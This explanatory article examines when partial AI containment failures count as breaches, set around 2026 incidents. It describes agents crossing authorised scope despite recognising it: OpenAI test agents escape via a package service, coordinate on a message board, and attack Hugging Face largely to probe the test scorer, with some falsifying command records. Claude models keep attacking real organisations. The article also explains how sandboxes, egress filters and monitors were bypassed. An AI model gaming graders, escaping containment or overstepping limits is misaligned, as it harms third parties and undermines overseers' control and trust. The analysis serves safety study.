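# When a partial containment failure of an AI system counts as a breach

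## What does it mean for an AI system to be contained, and for containment to fail in part?

Containment is the set of controls that limit what an AI system can reach, change or send out. It matters most for agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps, for example by running code, opening files or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its writing, and companies now give agents access to their internal systems. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the risk of giving this access into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood of failure, while the potential damage grows with every new capability and permission.

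*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) discussed containing human-level AI, which did not yet exist. It described containment as barriers against an AI that might falsify tests or hack outside computers, and proposed combining several different kinds of mechanisms so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole.

Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for several controls placed so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. A system built this way will often fail in part, when one control fails and another holds or detects the problem late. Somebody then has to decide how serious the event was. That decision became pressing in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

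### The layers

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a program or agent runs with restricted access. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a test environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The broader usage is a good guide to containment as a whole, because besides isolating the system, someone has to notice a failure, stop it and work out afterwards what happened.

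The innermost layer is the isolated environment where the agent's code runs. This is either a container, a walled-off compartment that shares the core of the host computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine generally isolates the agent better. Both should keep the agent away from the host's files and programs, so this layer fails when the agent reads or changes something on the host.

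Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, measured how often models can escape a container that has a known weakness planted in it. The large models escaped easily when the weakness was a common configuration mistake. On tasks of middle difficulty, the best of the models first tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 40% of the time. None of the models first tested solved any task in the two hardest grades. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released soon after the paper first appeared, saturated the benchmark, though it was allowed to process up to forty times as much text. Because the containers had planted flaws, these figures do not measure the odds of escape from a well-configured one.

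Containment also has to cover everything the system runs. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic warns that the sandbox around individual commands does not cover everything that runs in a session. A user who wants a single boundary around everything has to run the whole process inside it.

The next layer, the network filter, controls egress, which is traffic that leaves the contained environment for other systems or the internet. The filter should stop an agent from sending data to unapproved recipients and from fetching things it shouldn't have. Most filters allow some connections because the agent's work requires them. Claude Code's network isolation lets the agent connect only to approved servers, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025). OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it gave its test agents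 an internal copy of public software libraries so that they would not have to contact the public ones directly. This layer can fail indirectly when an agent with no internet connection of its own reaches the internet through a permitted service.

The machine wall and the network filter depend on each other, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents them as a pair. An agent with an open network can send out whatever it can read, and an agent that can rewrite any file may be able to change the filter's settings.

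Credentials and permissions, such as passwords, access keys and account roles, determine what the agent can do on the systems it reaches. This layer fails when a credential allows more than the task needs, when many agents share one credential (as many did at OpenAI until July 2026), or when an agent finds a credential that nobody meant it to have. Keeping credentials out of the agent's sandbox is safest. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leave it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

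Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also need protection because anyone with a copy can run the model without the other layers around it. Restricted storage and encryption should stop anyone from copying them, whether an outside thief, an employee or an agent running on the model. This layer fails when a copy ends up somewhere the developer does not control. In its incident report, OpenAI mentions the weights only when describing the clean-up. It locked down the weights of its internal research models by July 23, moved saved versions into restricted storage and began rekeying them.

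An output classifier is a separate model that scores what the main model writes and blocks text that looks dangerous, such as working attack code. Developers often screen incoming requests in the same way. This protection fails when a harmful answer gets through and, less obviously, when somebody has turned the classifier off, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI runs its cybersecurity tests without the production classifiers to learn what a model could do without them, so the test environment has to contain the model with one fewer layer of protection. OpenAI has since concluded that the classifiers would have flagged the agents' July output as unsafe, which may well be true, but they were not running at the time.

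Monitoring does not stop an agent by itself. Logs, alarms and automated review of the agent's reasoning give people a chance to step in, so monitoring fails if no alarm goes off or if nobody acts on one. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) attributes some of OpenAI's trouble to the second kind of failure, citing warning signs that staff saw in late May and did not act on. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing concerning activity. The monitor also has to be somewhere the agent cannot tamper with it. Babcock and colleagues noted that physically disconnecting a system from the internet does not protect the monitoring systems or the integrity of the tests.

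The last layer is the ability to shut the system down, which limits how long a failure runs and how far it spreads. This layer fails when the stop command arrives late, when nobody with the authority to give it is awake, or when it has to pass through the part of the system that has failed. Singh and colleagues point out that in robotics, a software stop is not independent if it waits in the same blocked message queue as everything else. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test run automatically if the staff on call do not answer an alert.

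The blocked queue is an instance of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several controls at once. Such a fault can cancel the benefit of defence in depth. Suppose each of three layers fails in one attempt out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million attempts. If all the failures come from a single fault that disables every layer, the three fail together once in a hundred attempts, and the second and third layers add no protection.

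### What can get out

An AI system's weights, data and actions can each escape containment. They differ in how much else escapes with them and in how much of the damage anyone can undo.

Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them has the model's full capability, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Leaked data and other outputs range from a customer file or a password to an answer that a classifier should have blocked. A company can remedy some of these losses, for example by replacing a stolen password within minutes, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record that someone has already read.

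An agent that deletes a record on someone else's server, places an order or logs in with a stranger's account has reached past its containment, even if no data leaves its own environment. The July incident involved both actions and data. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code.

A control that works against one kind of escape may be useless against another. The weights of large models are enormous files, so a cap on outgoing traffic can make them hard to smuggle out. The same cap won't stop a system from leaking a password or sending a short command that wipes a remote database, because both take very little traffic.

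### Boundaries of technology and boundaries of instruction

A boundary is a line that actions or data should not cross. Technical controls enforce some boundaries, for example by blocking access to a folder or a network connection. Others exist only as instructions, as when an operator tells an agent to "use only the test server" even though it could use a different one. A task's authorised scope is the set of systems and actions that the operator permits for it, and an agent can leave that scope without defeating any technical control.

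A boundary set by instructions is only as reliable as the model's judgement. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled exercise at Anthropic in which a deceptive message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to fetch the keys to a cloud account and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from a legitimate user and looked like work, so the model had little reason to be cautious. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the keys from being sent, however the model judged the request.

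Instructions still have some value. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Because the software changed along with the instructions, the reduction can't be attributed to the instructions alone. Some attacks would also remain. If, hypothetically, the rate fell a hundredfold from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a developer that performs ten thousand runs should still expect about ten attacks. Whether those attacks succeed depends on the technical boundaries.

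Classifiers fall somewhere between the two. They are technical in that they work whether or not the main model cooperates, but they too rely on a guess about a text's purpose.

### Crossing, near miss, partial failure and breach

In a hypothetical case, a firm runs an office assistant agent that answers staff questions and drafts letters. Its permissions should keep it out of a folder of salary records, but the folder's settings contain a mistake. The agent opens the folder, reads a file and tries to email it to an outside accountant. The mail filter blocks the message.

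Reading the file was a crossing, which means passing a boundary without permission, regardless of the consequences. The email was an attempted crossing, since the filter blocked it. The episode as a whole was a partial containment failure, because at least one control failed while another stopped the effect. It was also a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm outside but did not.

A partial failure and a near miss often coincide, as they do here, but they need not. Suppose the agent had sent two files in separate emails and the filter had caught only the second. Containment would still have failed only in part, but it would not have been a near miss, because a stranger would have received a salary file. Or suppose the filter had been down and the email had bounced because the agent mistyped the address. That would have been a near miss, but only luck would have prevented harm,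 since no control held. And if the folder had been open all along and the agent had only been instructed to stay out of it, reading the file would still have been a crossing, though no technical control would have broken.

It is harder to say whether there was a breach, which here means a crossing that amounts to loss of the core safety boundary. "Core safety boundary" has no standard definition, so the working definition is the boundary on which the case for running the system safely depends. (The formal version of such a case is a safety case, a structured argument that connects claims to evidence.) Whether there was a breach therefore depends on why the firm thought the assistant was safe to run. If the reason was that no personal data could leave the company, the case depended on the mail filter, which held, so there was no breach. But if the reason was that the assistant would never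 see salary records, because it talks to all the staff and might repeat what it has read, there was a breach as soon as the agent read the file.

Marchand and colleagues based their experiment on this difference. They put each container inside a virtual machine and told the agents to escape from the container. They wanted to measure these escapes, and their argument that the experiment was safe depended on the virtual machine.

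Companies do not always state which boundary counts. OpenAI's August 2026 report lists violations of "a critical security boundary" among the alerts severe enough to page staff at any hour, but does not define the phrase. OpenAI writes that it is developing a framework of severity levels that will set out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary.

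## Which boundaries fell in OpenAI's July 2026 test failure, and in what order?

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves that it succeeded by submitting a "flag", secret data that it should be able to read only after breaking in. In July 2026 OpenAI was running this test on several models, two of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt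 is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI let the three investigate on its premises, and their report is the main outside check on the company's account of the agents' behaviour.

The test's creators estimate that the named weakness gives no way into 30 to 40% of the target programs, so those tasks have no solution. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks, and OpenAI traces much of what followed to them. The same tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

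OpenAI intended each ExploitGym agent to work alone in its own container, without internet access. The containers could still reach the internal package service that OpenAI's agents used to fetch software. This service ran JFrog's Artifactory software and had its own internet connection for downloading packages. Some other workloads could also read web pages through a filtered cache.

### The order of events

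The table follows OpenAI's event log, which gives times in UTC. The May events happened in training runs, and those from June 26 onwards happened in cybersecurity tests.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Boundary lost | What still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tries to reach the internet through the package service and fails | None | The block on internet access |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service | Separation between agents | The block on internet access |
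| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package service | The block on internet access | Administrator control of the service |
| June 26 | Agents become administrators of the service | Control of the service | Hugging Face's production systems |
| June 27 | An alarm goes off, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required | None new, but the response fails | The alarm |
| July 4–5 | The service collapses under agent traffic, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Availability of the service | A second alarm, after which staff take the service offline |
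| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests with a rebuilt service | None | The repaired route to administrator control |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | The block on internet access and the separation between agents | Administrator control of the service, until July 13 |
| July 9 | Agents take over the virtual machine around their container and run code in an outside customer's application | The machine wall and the first outside workload | The block on direct outgoing connections |
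| July 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face's internal boundary | Hugging Face's public models and packages |
| July 12–13 | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems and copy private code | Hugging Face's credentials and source code | Hugging Face's public models and packages |
| July 19 | Agents become administrators of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alarm leads staff to stop the tests | OpenAI's internal infrastructure | OpenAI's customer data and products |
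| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion, tells the company and goes public | None new | |

The first crossings were small and had mundane causes. On May 8 an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access to open the documents, so the agent tried to make the package service fetch them. On May 12 an agent that lacked a data file left a note in the service asking others to upload it. By May 13 other agents were finding such notes, which grew into a message board. The agents posted with a credential that OpenAI had given to all of them, so no technical control broke. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents separate, but nothing in the package service enforced this.

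On May 26, agents crossed the internet boundary by two routes. Some went through the package service, partly with the help of tips from the message board. Others were allowed to read web pages through the filtered cache, but also used it to write. With six user tokens they found exposed online, they created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July intrusion, but the May episode was the first confirmed case of these agents writing to an outside company's platform, more than six weeks before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

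In June the agents went from using the package service to controlling it. They gave themselves administrator accounts on June 26 and were soon running their own commands on the service. After the service went down, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, closed the flaw that had made the agents administrators, and limited the requests that agents could send. The repairs seemed to work at first, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6. But at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service had started, agents were online again through a different flaw they had found in the same product.

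The clearest example of one layer holding while another failed came on July 9. An agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

On the same day, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application required no password. Modal says that its own platform and isolation were not compromised, which fits OpenAI's finding that the agents controlled the customer's container but nothing beneath it. The container gave them freer access to the internet and a base for their later actions. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, agents obtained secrets from one of Hugging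 Face's production servers, and shortly after 16:00 an agent ran its first command on one of those servers.

### How a permitted service became a route out

The network rules allowed an ExploitGym agent to contact the package service and the package service to contact the internet, but no rule allowed the agent to contact the internet itself. An agent that could get the service to send requests for it could therefore reach the internet, which neither permission was meant to allow. The network controls worked in the narrow sense that they refused a direct connection from the agent's machine and let the package service connect because it needed to.

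This kind of gap is easy to miss when engineers check one permission at a time, because each looks reasonable by itself. Without access to packages, the agents would have found many tasks impractical, and a package service that can't download new packages soon goes out of date. The danger comes from combining the permissions, so engineers also need to check what an agent can reach through the systems it has access to. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion and no longer allows its high-risk workloads "direct or transitive" internet access, where "transitive" means through another system.

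The route also depended on flaws in the package service that OpenAI and JFrog did not know about beforehand. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that one release of the product lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The message board, however, did not depend on unknown flaws. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and they understand that the product was never explicitly designed to separate its users' activity. Agents could also see traces of other agents' downloads, which is how some of them learned that other agents were present.

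The package service had become a common cause of failure for several boundaries. The block on internet access, the separation between agents, and the integrity of some of the software that OpenAI's machines loaded all depended on it. On July 9, agents placed an altered copy of a test program where OpenAI's systems might later have fetched it under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine fetched it.

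As part of its service, Hugging Face lets anyone with an account upload datasets, which it then processes on its own machines. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began in this data-processing pipeline. The servers behind the upload service held credentials for more sensitive systems. The agents also relayed some of their traffic through ordinary public services, including Hugging Face's own, which made it harder to distinguish from normal use.

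Since July, OpenAI has been putting independent network controls around both the sandbox and the wider cluster. It also removed the package service from the affected research environment. That is a more convincing repair than the one of July 6, when OpenAI left the service connected to the internet and assumed that its remaining defences were sound. Only testing can show whether the new controls are as independent as OpenAI intends.

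### How far the agents got

The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one underlying server and administrator access to one cluster, a group of machines that a company manages as a unit. They also created a privileged workload in a second cluster. They went from a single machine to administrative or host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Along the way, they collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

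In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and that its published software was clean. The agents did alter one private repository and propose a change to its code. The change never became part of the company's software, because the proposal was closed and its branch deleted.

The agents took much less than they could have. According to a later technical timeline from Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. But OpenAI's log shows that they also held production database credentials and dozens of keys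 to other companies' services. The incident therefore ranks as much less serious when graded by what the agents took than by what their credentials opened.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 of those that did later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack.

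Some of the difference probably comes from selection, not from the board turning harmless agents into attackers. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and those agents may have been more likely to join an attack anyway. But the board clearly made the attack more effective, because it made one agent's discovery available to hundreds, and agents close to the end of their own runs passed on what they had learned. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time.

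The attack seems to have subsided partly by accident. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended them but do not know which one. Nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed the attack, so this can hardly count as a control that worked. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's estimates that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and that its reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions.

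### The warnings that OpenAI had

Staff had several chances to stop this earlier. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

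The June 27 alarm was more specific. A monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. These two uses would matter most in July. Staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and OpenAI does not explain why. One reason may be that network scanning is easily mistaken for a normal part of a hacking test. The agents had also not yet touched Hugging Face's production systems.

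Eight days later, incident responders dealt with the collapsed package service. They found unauthorised administrator accounts and commands and correctly treated this as a compromise of the service. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see the significance of communication between agents. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. So OpenAI had the relevant knowledge on June 27 but restarted the tests on July 7 without acting on it.

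The monitoring tools worked on June 27 and July 5, and people looked into both alarms within a reasonable time. But OpenAI lacked a way to tell the people deciding about the restart what the first alarm meant. It has since written rules on who must receive an alert and when a run must pause.

OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI had applied them to many training runs and to most internal use of coding agents. According to OpenAI, the monitors it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is assessing its own system, and it improved the monitors' ability to spot this sort of behaviour after the incident. An alert would also have helped only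 if somebody had responded to it differently than on June 27.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. When it published its disclosure on July 16, it did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

By July 19 agents were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure. At 12:03 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on accounts connected with the package service, and this alert finally led OpenAI to its own agents. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and that response, agents read 956 stored secrets, escaped from a container to the server it ran on, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Agents running a second internal model did some of this, after finding key material that earlier agents had left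 in the package service. Cleanup after a containment failure therefore has to include whatever the agents stored, since another agent may find it.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

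### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but almost everything they examined dated from July 7 or later. The May training runs, the attack on OpenAI's own cluster and the quality of OpenAI's response were outside their scope. For the missed signals in particular, there is only OpenAI's word, although the company has little obvious reason to invent evidence against itself.

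Their evidence is much better for the week of the attack. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts have small gaps, and in about 7% of them an agent had falsified the record of a command it ran. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that more careful ones would have been harder to find.

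People could read only a tiny part of this material, which is a more awkward limitation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and they cannot rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. This is less of a worry for message counts than for judgements about what an agent was trying to do.

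OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the places they mark. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

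### Were the agents looking for answers or for the examiner?

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as cheating by looking up answers. According to the report, agents that were stuck on ExploitGym searched online for solutions, guessed that Hugging Face might host some, and broke in to get them. OpenAI had given a similar explanation in an early statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

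Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records of earlier test runs, which might reveal how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it. The agents had little need for an answer key, because within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some of them had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, in which case a flag obtained without a legitimate break-in would not count.

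The investigators' evidence comes from 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, early on July 11. Their AI assistants sorted the reasons that appeared in each agent's written reasoning:

| Reason for joining | Agents mentioning it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
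| Helping other agents | 21 |

So most agents mentioned both disputed motives. When the assistants had to pick a primary one, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail and consider the two motives often ambiguous. An agent that looks for a record of someone else's successful attempt could be after the answer, the scorer's verdict on it, or both. The five datasets Hugging Face identified are consistent with either account.

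The investigators' version seems better supported, mainly because an agent that already has the correct flag needs some other reason to keep going, and a mistaken belief about the scorer supplies one. OpenAI nearly concedes this in its summary of August 26. It still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also reports that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases reasoning about the scorer kept them working on Hugging Face. The two accounts therefore differ more in emphasis than in fact. The belief was mistaken because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had on July 9.

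The dispute affects which repairs look promising. If the agents were after answers, keeping solutions out of their reach should help, but this would have done little to stop agents that already had their flags and were trying to satisfy an imaginary examiner. Both accounts support rewarding a model for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, a change OpenAI says it is making.

Neither account implies that the agents mistook the attack for part of the test. Transcripts released to the investigators suggest that the agents did consider it cheating, although Fortune had suggested in July, a little before the release, that they may not have. Each agent had instructions to use only the named weakness. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others called the attack unethical or out of scope, but usually carried on. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to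 run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission.

A few agents refused to take part. The group also rejected a proposal to email the owner of a restricted dataset because it would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. Such restraint was rare. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

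## Is it a breach when the boundary was misconfigured, missing or simulated?

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by defeating controls. In other cases from 2026, agents did not have to defeat any controls to go where they should not have gone. Some operators had left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, one had connected it on purpose, and in some cases the "outside" that the agents attacked was simulated. People who argue about whether these cases were breaches tend to mix up three questions, whose answers often differ within a single case: whether a control failed, whether the system exceeded its authorised scope, and whether it knew what it was doing.

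### A test environment open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered outsiders' live systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of the runs involved the same one. The tests used an environment from Irregular, a contractor that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Claude's task was to break into another machine and retrieve a flag. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither company knew the machines were online.

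Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Statements here about what a model "believed" are inferences, mostly from the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

| Model | What it reached | What it believed | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One organisation's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | That the target was part of the exercise, and later, in all four runs, that it was a real system | No |
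| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, then more of one security company's infrastructure | That it might be on the real internet, then that it was in a simulation after all | No |
| An internal research model (one run) | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | That the target was part of the exercise, until it noticed that the machine belonged to an unrelated cloud account | Yes |

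Early on, Mythos 5 correctly wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. To open an account on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, it spent some time looking for a phone number and tried to obtain money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human tester would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise, and considers the behaviour poor whatever the model believed.

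Nobody noticed the intrusions as they happened. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three on July 24, the day after it began looking. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had detected nothing. PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package after about an hour, but it had already run on the 15 systems.

In a fourth, earlier case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's first search missed the batch of transcripts that contained this run. The company found it in August while collecting material for METR, which is investigating the incidents. According to the threat-tracking site OffSeq, a second-hand source, the model again assumed that its actions were an authorised part of the exercise.

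Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, Infosecurity Magazine reported when the company disclosed the fourth case on September 9. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

Irregular's environment also caused problems for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test and operated the site with credentials it had found. As in the Opus 4.7 case, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. The model had been told that it had no internet access and took the site for part of the simulation. OpenAI does not report that the model ever realised its mistake. Irregular told OpenAI about the case on July 29,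 two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular to its own case.

OpenAI says Irregular has reported related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies that have reported agents going rogue. When several developers rely on one contractor, a single mistake in its environment can cause containment to fail for all of them.

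### Operator error or escape?

Fortune (2026) reported that Claude "broke out" of an environment that should have been isolated. Anthropic disputes that description, pointing out that OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get online, whereas Claude used a path that was already open. It calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and set-up around a model during a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developer did not want.

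There are good reasons for this view. Claude's operators had given it false information about its surroundings, set no limits on where it could look for the flag, and assigned it a task that consisted of breaking into systems. Realistic targets are normal in such tests, so a company that looked real was only weak evidence that it was. If a locksmith agreed to test the locks of a mock bank and the client sent him to a real one by mistake, most people would blame the client, at least for the first door the locksmith opened.

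The reply is that Claude still entered outsiders' systems. If a stranger reads an organisation's live database, the organisation is no better off because the stranger thought the database was fictional. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, takes a similar view, on the grounds that a malfunction due to the misconfiguration directly caused unauthorised access. The entry's text is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

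Under the working definition of a breach, the reply is right. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models, which it says is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Isolation from the internet was therefore the core safety boundary. Because that isolation was missing, the models were able to reach the internet, and this counts as a breach regardless of who left the gap.

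The boundary was gone before Claude did anything. Any other run on a machine with the same fault was also uncontained, including runs in which Claude found its flag quickly and never looked further. Those runs involved no crossing, so they were not breaches, and an operator that counts only intrusions will miss them.

The misunderstanding about the network also weakened more than one layer of protection. Switching off the classifiers was acceptable only because the environment was supposed to be sealed, and it wasn't. Claude's prompt contained the same false assumption, which removed much of Claude's reason to be careful and, with it, most of whatever protection its own judgement might have offered. This is a common-cause failure in which the layers are disabled by a mistaken belief rather than a broken component.

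The operator-error argument is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that when a model recognised a real system and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's description of the four runs mentions this assumption in only two of them. In the other two, the model apparently knew that it was attacking a real organisation and continued anyway, so the false prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

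Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not an experiment. It also concedes that this model went too far, because it had already compromised a company before it stopped.

The operator-error argument does settle where repairs should start. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented these cases by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and they would have found the problem sooner by monitoring the logs during the tests. Neither measure requires a better model. But checking the configuration might not have revealed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used.

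A later mistake at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that the effect of a misconfiguration depends heavily on whether other controls still hold. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration let two OpenAI models begin a simulated attack from further inside the target network than AISI had intended. The models completed every uninterrupted run. AISI had kept the internet off throughout, so the error only made the results harder to interpret. Irregular's mistake was also a misconfiguration, but in AISI's case the core safety boundary was intact.

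### Internet access on purpose

AISI had a more serious incident in July 2026, with the network set up as intended. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

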